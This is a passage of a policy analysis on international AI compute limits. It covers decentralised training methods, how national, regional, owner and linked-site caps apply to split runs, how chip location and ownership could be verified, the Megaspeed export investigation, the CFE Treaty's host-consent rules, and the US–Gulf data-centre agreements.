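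The original DiLoCo method sent each update all at once, so the link was idle for most of the round and overloaded at the end. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. Combined with rounding each number in the update to 4 bits, this cuts the required bandwidth about a hundredfold, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

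In the 2023 and 2025 versions, a slow or broken site could hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this dependence. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and lets the rest catch up later. The sites can also use different generations of chips.

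*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model was trained across four regions of the United States, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

It is less clear how much quality these methods lose. Epoch AI cites *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) for the finding that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If this trend held up to 10,000 sites, reaching the same result would take six times as much computation. The newer experiments suggest a smaller loss. Models trained by eight separate groups of chips averaged 64.1% on benchmarks,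 compared with 64.4% for ordinary training, and results were comparable for models of up to 9 billion parameters. These findings may not conflict, since average benchmark scores are noisy and could hide a modest loss of efficiency. The experiments also used models far smaller than one trillion parameters, although Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

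A limit on each country's computing capacity would be ineffective even with the worse figure. The table shows how long a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at 40% of peak speed if each country could host 1 million H100-equivalents.

| Where the run takes place | Extra computation needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One country | None | 29 days |
| Four countries | None | 7 days |
| Four countries | 50% | 11 days |

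The penalty would have to be fourfold before the developer did better by staying in one country.

Another limitation of DiLoCo, as *FoMoE* (2026) points out, is that every site has to store the whole model, and each exchange is often hundreds of gigabytes. A campus with 100,000 chips can manage this easily, but most universities and hobbyists can't.

### Training over the ordinary internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across their own clusters from communities that train models together over the internet. Community projects have to work with connections of perhaps a few hundred megabits per second and with participants who may leave at any time, but they have trained some fairly large models.

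The largest completed run of this kind with published results produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). After about every 20 minutes of training, each participant sent only the largest 1 in 64 of its changes to the model, rounded to 2 bits, and saved the rest to add to later updates. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2023.

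The methods have improved quickly since INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues calculate that participants in its training spent about 18% of their time exchanging data, although the model was a seventh of the size of the newer one.

Other projects split the model instead of the data, so that participants need less memory. Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. They divided the model into seven stages and compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports a test of a model with 100 billion parameters on 48 older A100 chips in five US data centres. The project stopped the run after two days to save money, when the model had processed only 1.1 billion tokens. The run was long enough to measure speed but provides little evidence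 about the quality of a finished model.

| Run | Parameters | Where the chips were | Result compared with a single site |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 participants | 18% of time spent on exchanges |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at a time | 5.5% of time spent on exchanges |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 machines over 40 days | 63% of the efficiency |
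| Orion-100B | 100 billion | Five data centres | About 65% of the speed while training |

The percentages measure different things. Covenant-72B's 94.5%, for example, accounts for time spent on exchanges but not for any loss in what the model learns per step, so the run was not necessarily 94.5% as efficient as one on a single site.

These runs are small by the standards of the leading companies. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took:

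6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is less than a two-thousandth of 10²⁷, but almost half of the 10²⁴ that the MIRI draft treaty would allow. Training over the internet therefore matters more for a treaty with a low limit than for one aimed only at the largest models.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the projects can gather enough chips this decade. Its main point of comparison is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, which at its peak had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Such a run would be well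 short of the frontier but 20 times over the limit in the MIRI draft.

Projects that rent machines far apart can also face high fees for transferring data. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) cites measurements across several continents in which these fees could exceed the cost of the machines. A company with its own fibre doesn't pay them.

### Finished models and separate trials

Running a finished model, called inference, is much easier to spread across countries than training one. Each user's request is separate, so a data centre in Brazil with its own copy of the model can answer a question without any data from a data centre in Norway. The developer has to send each data centre the model only once per version. A company could spread its inference over 30 countries with ordinary connections and lose almost nothing.

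Much of modern training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks, such as mathematical problems, and a program scores the attempts. Training makes the successful kinds of attempts more likely. The attempts don't depend on each other, so chips in different places can generate them separately and send back the text and scores. An attempt of 100,000 tokens, at four bytes each, is only 0.4 megabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model.

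The larger transfer goes the other way, because the chips that make the attempts need updated parameters. The model they run can usually be slightly out of date. Epoch AI says it is often two to five updates behind the one in training, which leaves time for the new parameters to arrive. INTELLECT-2, the largest reinforcement learning run over the internet that Epoch AI found, used more than 800 machines to train a model with 32 billion parameters. The chips that made the attempts used four times as much compute as the chips that updated the model, so about 80% of the compute was in the part that is easy to spread across locations.

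*TensorHub* (2026) tested the same division of labour with two data centres. When every chip in the second data centre fetched new parameters directly from the first, each waited 7.8 seconds. When a system sent the parameters across once and copied them locally, only the first two chips had to wait for the transfer, and they waited 2.5 seconds.

*Pretraining*, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, is therefore the hardest part to split. Epoch AI used it as a worst case in its example of a 10-gigawatt cluster, but expected much of such a cluster's capacity to go to reinforcement learning and generating training data. The larger the share of computing that goes to these more easily split tasks, the less a limit on one country's or region's capacity restricts model development.

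### The effect on each kind of limit

Suppose a run uses 1 million H100-equivalents in each of four countries, two in Asia and two in Europe. Each country has a cap of 1 million, and each region has a cap of 2 million. Each owner also has a cap of 2 million, and an agreement might set the same cap for the combined chips at sites that work together.

| Limit | One company owns all four sites | Four companies own one site each |
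|---|---|---|
| 1 million per country | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| 2 million per region | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| 2 million per owner | Over by 2 million | Within the limit |
| 2 million for linked sites | Over by 2 million | Over by 2 million |

A territorial ceiling on computing capacity does little to restrict a training run split across countries, especially if one company owns both the sites and the fibre connecting them. It still limits how much of the run each country can host. Splitting a run doesn't add chips, so the run can't exceed the sum of the ceilings in the countries where the developer has access.

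The ceiling still limits how many chips a government can seize in a breakout. With DiLoCo, however, that government would also get a full copy of the partly trained model, because every site has one. Splitting the model between countries would avoid this, but it would require much more network traffic. In Pluralis-8B, for instance, no participant held all the parameters.

Splitting a run also reduces a host country's power to stop it. If one of the four countries cut the electricity, the other three could continue training by using the method of Douillard, Rush and colleagues. A run of 10²⁷ operations would then take up to 10 days instead of 7. If each country held a different part of the model, losing one country would stop the run until the developer restored that part elsewhere.

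A regional ceiling is somewhat stronger than a national one. If Malaysia and Indonesia count toward the same limit, a developer gains nothing by linking data centers in the two countries and would have to use another region, often across an ocean. That distance is a real obstacle to training an extremely large model when updates are exchanged at every step. It matters much less for methods that need only a few gigabits per second, and hardly at all for generating the attempts used in reinforcement learning. How well a regional ceiling works therefore depends partly on developers' training methods, which could change within a few years of signing.

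An owner cap applies wherever the chips are, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a run between its own campuses. The cap is weaker against companies that pool their chips. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B over the course of the run, and ten companies with 1 million chips each could in principle train one model on 10 million. A user limit could count the whole run against whoever organises it, but the companies might share that role equally.

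The agreement would deal with both problems if it added up all the chips working on one model, whatever their country or owner, as the US rule of November 2026 does for data centres that run as one. This would not fix the territorial ceiling, however. Counting the full 4 million chips against each of the four hosts' ceilings would count every chip four times, and counting only each host's own million gives the same result as before. The total needs a separate limit, on the run or on the organisations behind it.

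Drafters would also have to decide when sites count as linked. Link speed is a poor test by itself, since Google DeepMind's four regions exchanged data at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, well below the MIRI draft's 25-gigabit threshold. The draft's other test, whether chips work on the same jobs, would cover that run. It is less clear whether that test should count chips that only generate attempts at problems for reinforcement learning. Excluding them would have missed four-fifths of the compute in INTELLECT-2, but including them could bring in ordinary inference sites if a developer trains its next model on text those sites produce.

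## Whether location or ownership is easier to verify

Territorial ceilings, owner caps and limits on linked sites all depend on someone counting chips, and a government that distrusts the count has little reason to respect the limit. So far, researchers using public sources have been much better at identifying the owners of AI chips than at finding the buildings that house them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten) reports that, of 20.2 million frontier chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78%) to their corporate owners but identified the facilities housing only 15%.

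The two research projects did different work, so their results don't show that ownership is five times easier to verify. For owners, Epoch AI estimated how many chips each major company had acquired. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a few estimates cover most of it. For locations, Epoch AI confirmed individual sites from permits, company documents and satellite images, and looked only for large ones. One company's chips may be in dozens of places, each requiring a separate investigation. Treaty inspectors could demand a list of sites and then visit them, and an intelligence agency could use informants and intercepted messages. Epoch AI could do none of this, so its figures don't show how much either would find.

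The located share has also risen quickly. The project began with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* put its coverage at 26% of global capacity at the end of March 2026. By mid-September, Epoch AI had reached an estimated 44% across 86 sites, and it has since extended the list to 99. The 15% figure therefore mostly reflected how much of the search the researchers had finished. Coverage of China is still thin. Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building.

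(Koopmanschap and Barten call their units chips, but Epoch AI gives the same total of 20.2 million in H100-equivalents, so the percentages probably measure capacity.)

Verifying a territorial ceiling requires knowing only which country a chip is in, not its address, and verifying a cap on states requires knowing only the owner's nationality, so neither percentage measures quite what a treaty would need. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China. Adding these to the 15.7 million would let a cap on states cover 83% of the total. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

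### Finding a data centre from outside

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment on or beside a building is the best clue to what is inside. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how this clue becomes less useful as sites get smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
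| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would be unusual. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance.

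Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find undisguised sites above about 10 megawatts. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on one analysis, which used a computer program to classify satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies, with better images and more analysts, may be able to find smaller sites.

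Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power steadily. The number of sites to check also grows quickly as the power threshold falls. The paper cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The utility also has to share its records, which it probably won't do if its government is hiding the site.

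Permits are useful where the public can read them. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI used land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and images of cooling equipment. A treaty could require every party to publish such maps and permits, but a secret project would presumably not apply for a permit in its own name.

### Megawatts are not compute

Cooling equipment shows roughly how much power a site can use, but not which chips are using it, so an observer who ranks sites by power may misjudge which has more computing capacity. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has an IT power capacity of 1,037 megawatts, compared with 824 at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas. But Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has 818,000 H100-equivalents and Abilene has 1,019,000.

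The difference can also grow at a single site. Epoch AI estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of IT power, and projects that it will have 904,000 and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Capacity per megawatt would rise from about 840 H100-equivalents to 2,290. At the later ratio, a 10-megawatt site would hold almost 23,000 H100-equivalents, so the smallest site that satellites can reliably find will contain more compute over time.

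Inspectors inside a building can verify which chips are there by checking the model and serial number of each chip, or of a random sample. Gathering chips at a few declared sites would make this quicker, and satellites could then be used mainly to search for undeclared sites.

### Why hidden sites are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: watching the chips inside declared sites, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. They expect the third to fail first as the threshold for a violation falls. Inspectors can watch every declared chip however low the threshold is, and in the worst case can shut the site down. New chips come from a very concentrated supply chain, in which TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and three companies make high-bandwidth memory. But smaller hidden sites are harder to find,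 because they have fewer staff, use less power, and resemble many more ordinary buildings.

How useful satellites are depends on the limit. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, a container with 100 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations in four months, while a site with 10,000 would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷. Satellites are therefore fairly adequate for policing a ban on the largest training runs, although several hidden sites could share a run. They would not work as the main check on a ban at 10²⁴ operations.

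A territorial ceiling tolerates small omissions better than either ban. If a country may hold 8 million H100-equivalents, a hidden site with 10,000 adds about an eighth of a percent. Eighty such sites would put it 10% over, but hiding eighty would be much harder than hiding one. Accurate counts at large sites matter more here, because misjudging the chips at one campus like Abilene could produce an error of several hundred thousand.

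Verification is harder if a government deliberately hides a data centre, for example underground or inside a factory that already needs a lot of cooling. The paper finds that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. It also uses the ownership data to set a rough upper bound. If investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million to owners, around a million would be unaccounted for, and no hidden cluster could be larger than that. This limit offers little reassurance, because on the MIRI draft's assumptions a million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 12 days.

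A register that tracked each new chip from the factory would make untracked chips a smaller share of the world's stock over time. If governments started one before they agreed on a cap, and the stock tripled each year, chips made before the register would be a ninth of the total after two years. Starting the register only once a cap had stopped the stock from growing would leave untracked chips as a large share of it.

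### Chips that report where they are

A chip could also help to prove its own location. In the usual design, the maker builds a secret key into each chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond, so the delay gives a maximum distance. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 5 milliseconds:

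300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 km

The chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the key or tampering with the chip. The server has to repeat the test often because the owner could ship the chip elsewhere the day after it passes. If a chip doesn't reply, inspectors learn only that it is switched off, disconnected or broken.

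This test suits an export ban better than a ceiling on each country. Johor Bahru in Malaysia, where Epoch AI lists a large data centre, is across a narrow strait from Singapore. The extra distance changes a signal's round-trip time by a fraction of a millisecond, which is less than ordinary network delays. The test could show that a chip had not gone to China, but not whether it counted toward Malaysia's ceiling or Singapore's. Inspectors would still have to visit sites near borders unless the treaty put neighbouring countries under a joint ceiling.

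### Following a chip to its owner

Ownership checks start with the supplier's sales records, which name the first buyer. That buyer is often a server maker, so an investigator has to follow later invoices and customs forms to the company that installed the chips. In the deal that put 2,304 Nvidia chips in Jakarta, Nvidia's records would have led to Aivres, and Aivres's records to Indosat. INF Tech rented the cluster but bought no chips, so its name would have appeared only in the service contract.

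The investigator next looks up the buyer's shareholders in the company register, then the shareholders of each company among them, until the search reaches an ultimate parent. The search may end earlier, in a country that keeps shareholders' names secret or with a person who holds the shares on someone else's behalf. If the chips are leased, a finance company may hold title to them while an operator uses them for most of their working life, so the investigator needs the lease as well as the invoice, and the treaty has to specify which company counts as the owner.

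A sale of shares can change the ultimate parent of the company that owns the chips in a day without moving them, so an ownership count can go out of date much faster than a list of sites.

Customer checks extend verification from the owner of the chips to the renter. A cloud provider can ask who controls the customer, who pays and who will use the results. The reliability of the answers depends on how willing the provider is to question them, and a provider with many idle chips may be reluctant to do so.

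Even for the best-known developers, outsiders know much less about who uses chips than about who owns them. Epoch AI names Google as the owner of the chips in Omaha but marks Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The last column shows what these estimates would imply for a user limit of 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

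| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Within a limit of 1.5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Unclear |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Unclear |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Unclear |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Yes |

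The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products. Inspectors with access to Google's records could narrow the range, but they would be relying on internal accounts that Google can change.

Published plans for AI agreements focus more on locations than on customers. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations. Only two would require cloud providers to check their customers, and only two mention financial intelligence, such as tracing payments.

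### The Megaspeed investigation

The investigation of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, shows how long it can take to find out who is behind a purchase. According to a joint statement from the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents visited the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement, issued on 17 November 2026, announces no charges.

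On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, according to Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). The notice also lists six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In the notice, Commerce cites a significant risk of the companies "being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips but does not say that any diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

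Reports of the case raise two suspicions. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) says that Megaspeed may have routed restricted chips to buyers in China. Rhodium Group describes an investigation into whether Megaspeed supplied computing capacity to Chinese customers, which it could have done without moving any chips. Inspectors could test the first suspicion by comparing the serial numbers in Megaspeed's data centres with Nvidia's sales records. Finding every chip in place would not settle the second, because customers could use the chips from anywhere. Until November 2026, renting to Chinese customers could also be lawful. The official statement doesn't give the results of the visit in June 2025.

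The corporate names in the list of companies can be confusing. The list gives "7Road International" as an alias of both the Singaporean and the Thai Megaspeed companies. It also places PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, although "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company. News reports disagree about who Apex Enterprise Solutions is affiliated with. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes all six other companies as Megaspeed's affiliates, but *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* calls Apex a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Under an owner cap based on the ultimate parent, any chips Apex owned would count toward a different company's limit depending on which report was right.

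Commerce could get sales records from an American supplier, had help from the Singaporean authorities and could threaten to cut off future chips, all advantages that a treaty body might lack. Even so, more than a year passed between the visit and the listing. An owner cap that relied on investigations like this would often find a violation long after the training run had finished.

### Six ways to check large-scale use

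*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, examines how to check what chips are being used for, which is harder than counting them. Drawing on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, it covers work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A state would declare its large clusters and what it used them for. Other states would then have to establish that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work is allowed, that the declared clusters do no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden clusters.

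A state that wants to cheat will choose the kind of violation that is easiest to get away with. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching each of the first three kinds but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the whole system has only about a 30% chance of catching that state. Better monitoring of declared sites would not help until the search for hidden ones improved.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each intended to cover all four points by itself. One uses security features inside the chips to record what they do. Two use equipment outside them, namely network taps that intercept data passing between chips and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely mostly on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation and all six were independent, together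 they would catch it 98% of the time:

1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.98

The paper concludes that states could eventually be confident in such a system, but not yet. A government could probably circumvent the three technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. The other three layers could start with relatively little preparation, and on the same assumptions would catch 88% of violations. That figure is probably too high, because a government that gave a secret project a small and loyal staff would weaken all three at once.

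Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use, because ownership declarations contain no models or code. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker and colleagues do not try to verify companies' ownership structures, though they note that some of their methods could help. Verifying an owner cap would therefore require both their six layers of verification and the slower work of tracing parent companies and leases.

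### Comparing the counts

| | Visible to outsiders | What a party can disguise | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Small or underground sites, and the type of chip inside | Nobody for satellite images; the host government for visits and power records |
| Ownership | Large companies' purchases, and public company registers | Parents behind shell companies, shareholders who act for others, and private leases | Suppliers, resellers, lenders and company registries, often in several countries |
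| Use of rented chips | Little beyond announced contracts | The real customer and the purpose of the work | Cloud providers and their customers |

Whether location or ownership is easier to verify depends on who is checking. A researcher with access only to public documents can assign most chips to an owner, because a few large companies buy most of them. An inspector with the right to enter buildings would probably find location easier, because chips are physical objects that can be recounted. Verifying ownership would still depend on documents, and would be hardest for companies whose documents are unreliable. This favours territorial ceilings over owner caps if a treaty gives inspectors good access, but only for sites that governments declare or that are large enough to find. User limits are the hardest to verify in either case.

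A treaty body could also check each count against the other. If sales and customs records showed that a country had imported 300,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors found only 220,000 at its declared sites, the government would have to explain where the remaining 80,000 were. Some might be broken, in storage or resold. The inspectors would at least know how many chips to look for, which they could not learn from satellite images or company registers alone.

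## What host-country consent can secure

Inspectors need access to a building to recount the chips in it, and the host government usually controls that access. An agreement could therefore require the host country's permission before anyone installs foreign-owned compute there, and make inspection one of the conditions. The CFE Treaty had a similar rule for foreign forces, which the parties strengthened in 1999.

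### From agreement to explicit consent

Article IV of the 1990 treaty, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's text, let members of an alliance fill each zone up to its limit, provided that no state stationed forces on another's territory "without the agreement of that State Party". The clause didn't specify what form the agreement had to take or what would happen if the host withdrew it.

The adapted treaty of 1999 made this a separate rule. Under Article I in the OSCE text, a state could keep equipment in another country only in conformity with international law, the host's explicit consent or a relevant UN Security Council resolution. The host had to consent in advance, and the consent had to "continue to be in effect", so a host could later withdraw it. Hosts were to express consent through the notifications that all the parties exchanged, so other governments could see what each host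 had accepted.

The rule also covered combat aircraft and attack helicopters, which the territorial ceilings left out. American aircraft in Germany would not have counted toward Germany's ceiling, but Germany would still have had to agree to them. A compute treaty could similarly require the host country's consent for remote users, who are hard to include in a territorial limit.

A host that consented to foreign tanks was still bound by its ceiling. It could exceed the ceiling by up to 153 foreign tanks for a temporary deployment, or by up to 459 in exceptional circumstances, but any excess over 153 required a conference of all the parties. Similarly, a country willing to host 5 million H100-equivalents would still need room for them under its limit, because its neighbours also have an interest in the total.

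### Russian forces in Georgia and Moldova

When the parties signed the adapted treaty, Russia had forces in Georgia and Moldova. In a joint statement with Georgia, attached to OSCE's *Final Act of the Conference of the States Parties* (1999), Russia promised to cut its tanks in Georgia to 153 by the end of 2000 and to close its bases at Gudauta and Vaziani by July 2001. Georgia agreed to let Russia keep equipment temporarily at two other bases, and the two countries would negotiate how long it could stay. Moldova, whose constitution prohibits foreign forces, renounced even temporary deployments. Russia promised to withdraw or destroy its treaty-limited equipment there by the end of 2001.

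NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had kept its promises, according to Graef's SIPRI Yearbook chapter, *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. Russia reduced its munitions in Moldova and signed a withdrawal agreement with Georgia in 2006, but the status of the breakaway regions in both countries remained unsettled. Russia said it had vacated the Gudauta base and that the remaining troops were peacekeepers, but Georgia denied that the base was empty, according to the Arms Control Association. Talks in 2010 and 2011 to save the treaty failed over the same conflicts.

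Moldova is still waiting for Russian troops to withdraw. In July 2026 Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, accused Moldova's own authorities of preventing a withdrawal. She said the troops' tasks were peacekeeping and guarding Soviet-era ammunition depots, according to Pro TV's *Maria Zaharova, noi acuzații* (2026). Popa's *Moldova apare pentru prima dată în declarația privind retragerea necondiționată* (2026) reports that sixteen states called for an unconditional withdrawal at a meeting of defence ministers that ended on 1 December.

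The explicit-consent rule never came into force, so these cases mainly tested the political promises that went with it. They still suggest that a host's refusal can influence other governments without removing foreign troops. Partly because Moldova refused consent, distant governments did not ratify the adapted treaty they had signed. But nobody made the Russian troops leave, and the treaty never took effect. Russia could also dispute what its forces were there for. The owner of a data centre could similarly describe a training cluster as a service for hospitals, so a host would need a way to check the purpose it had agreed to.

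### Two permissions for one campus

A foreign-owned AI campus that uses American chips now often needs permission from two governments, neither of which can make the other approve it. The host can block the site by refusing a building permit or a grid connection, and the United States can block it by refusing an export licence.

The two permissions tend to cover different things. A planning authority mainly looks at land, water, noise and electricity. It may never learn who will own the servers, and it often has no say if the owner later rents them to someone else. An export licence can name the recipient, restrict customers and require security measures. The government that licensed the chip exports may therefore know more about how a campus is used, and have more control over it, than the government that approved the building.

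A treaty that required host consent would have to close this gap, because otherwise the host's consent would cover little more than a large building and its substation.

### The Gulf agreements since May 2025

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) negotiated the best-known arrangement of this kind. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it and operate it with several US companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The announcement reserves the compute for the largest American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. Both governments would work on checking customers, and the UAE would take measures against diversion.

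In return for access to the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). These conditions affect the host's foreign policy as well as the campus.

Saudi Arabia has a similar partnership with the United States. Humain, the kingdom's main AI company, has backing from its sovereign wealth fund and plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity. The Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah* reported in September 2026 that Humain wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors and described its plans as on schedule despite the war with Iran.

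| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 5 gigawatts | More than 6 gigawatts |
| Main local company | G42 | Humain |
| Chips authorised in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
| Latest reported progress | First 200 megawatts expected in 2026 | On schedule, according to Humain |
| US export licences | Not needed by approved companies since July 2026 | Still needed |

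The authorisations come from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each company could buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, or about 133,000 H100s measured by TPP. These figures do not show how many chips were delivered.

The construction figures also mostly describe plans. The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. As of 26 October 2026, its first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned 5-gigawatt campus, had not started operating but were expected to that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). At the power needs of an H100, 200 megawatts would support about 133,000 chips and the full campus about 3.3 million, although newer chips would provide more computing from the same power. The planned campus alone would therefore exceed a territorial ceiling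 of 3 million H100-equivalents.

Since the Iranian attacks in the Gulf, officials have also considered spreading the campus's later phases across the country, putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. If the plan does change, consent to one campus would no longer cover everything the UAE is hosting, and inspectors would need access to several sites, including some that satellites can't see well.

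### What each side could take back

When the Commerce Department authorised the 35,000 chips for each company, it required them to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) discussed publishing those requirements as part of a clearer roadmap for exports to the Gulf. Unless they are published, a host's citizens and any third country worried about the campus can't easily judge them.

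In July 2026 the United States loosened its export controls on the UAE. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42 and its cloud business Core42, no longer need licences for AI chips. American companies operating there, such as Amazon and xAI, are also exempt. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE became the first Arab country in A:5, a group of trusted partners in US export law. Washington cited the UAE's help during the US campaign against Iran, trade, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the change as a reward.

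The chief executive of Core42, who has an obvious interest in easier access to chips, argued that the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren saw possible national security risks and wanted the commerce secretary to testify (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). The rule also promises favourable review of chip applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm that had used a digital currency from a company linked to the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment. A supplier's permission can evidently depend on matters other than a data centre's safety.

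The United States could still reverse the exemption with another rule, block future chip exports to the site or stop American companies from supporting it. It also appears to have kept some control over whom the site can serve, because the November 2026 limits on serving Chinese companies apply worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster. But it can't easily recover chips that are already in Abu Dhabi.

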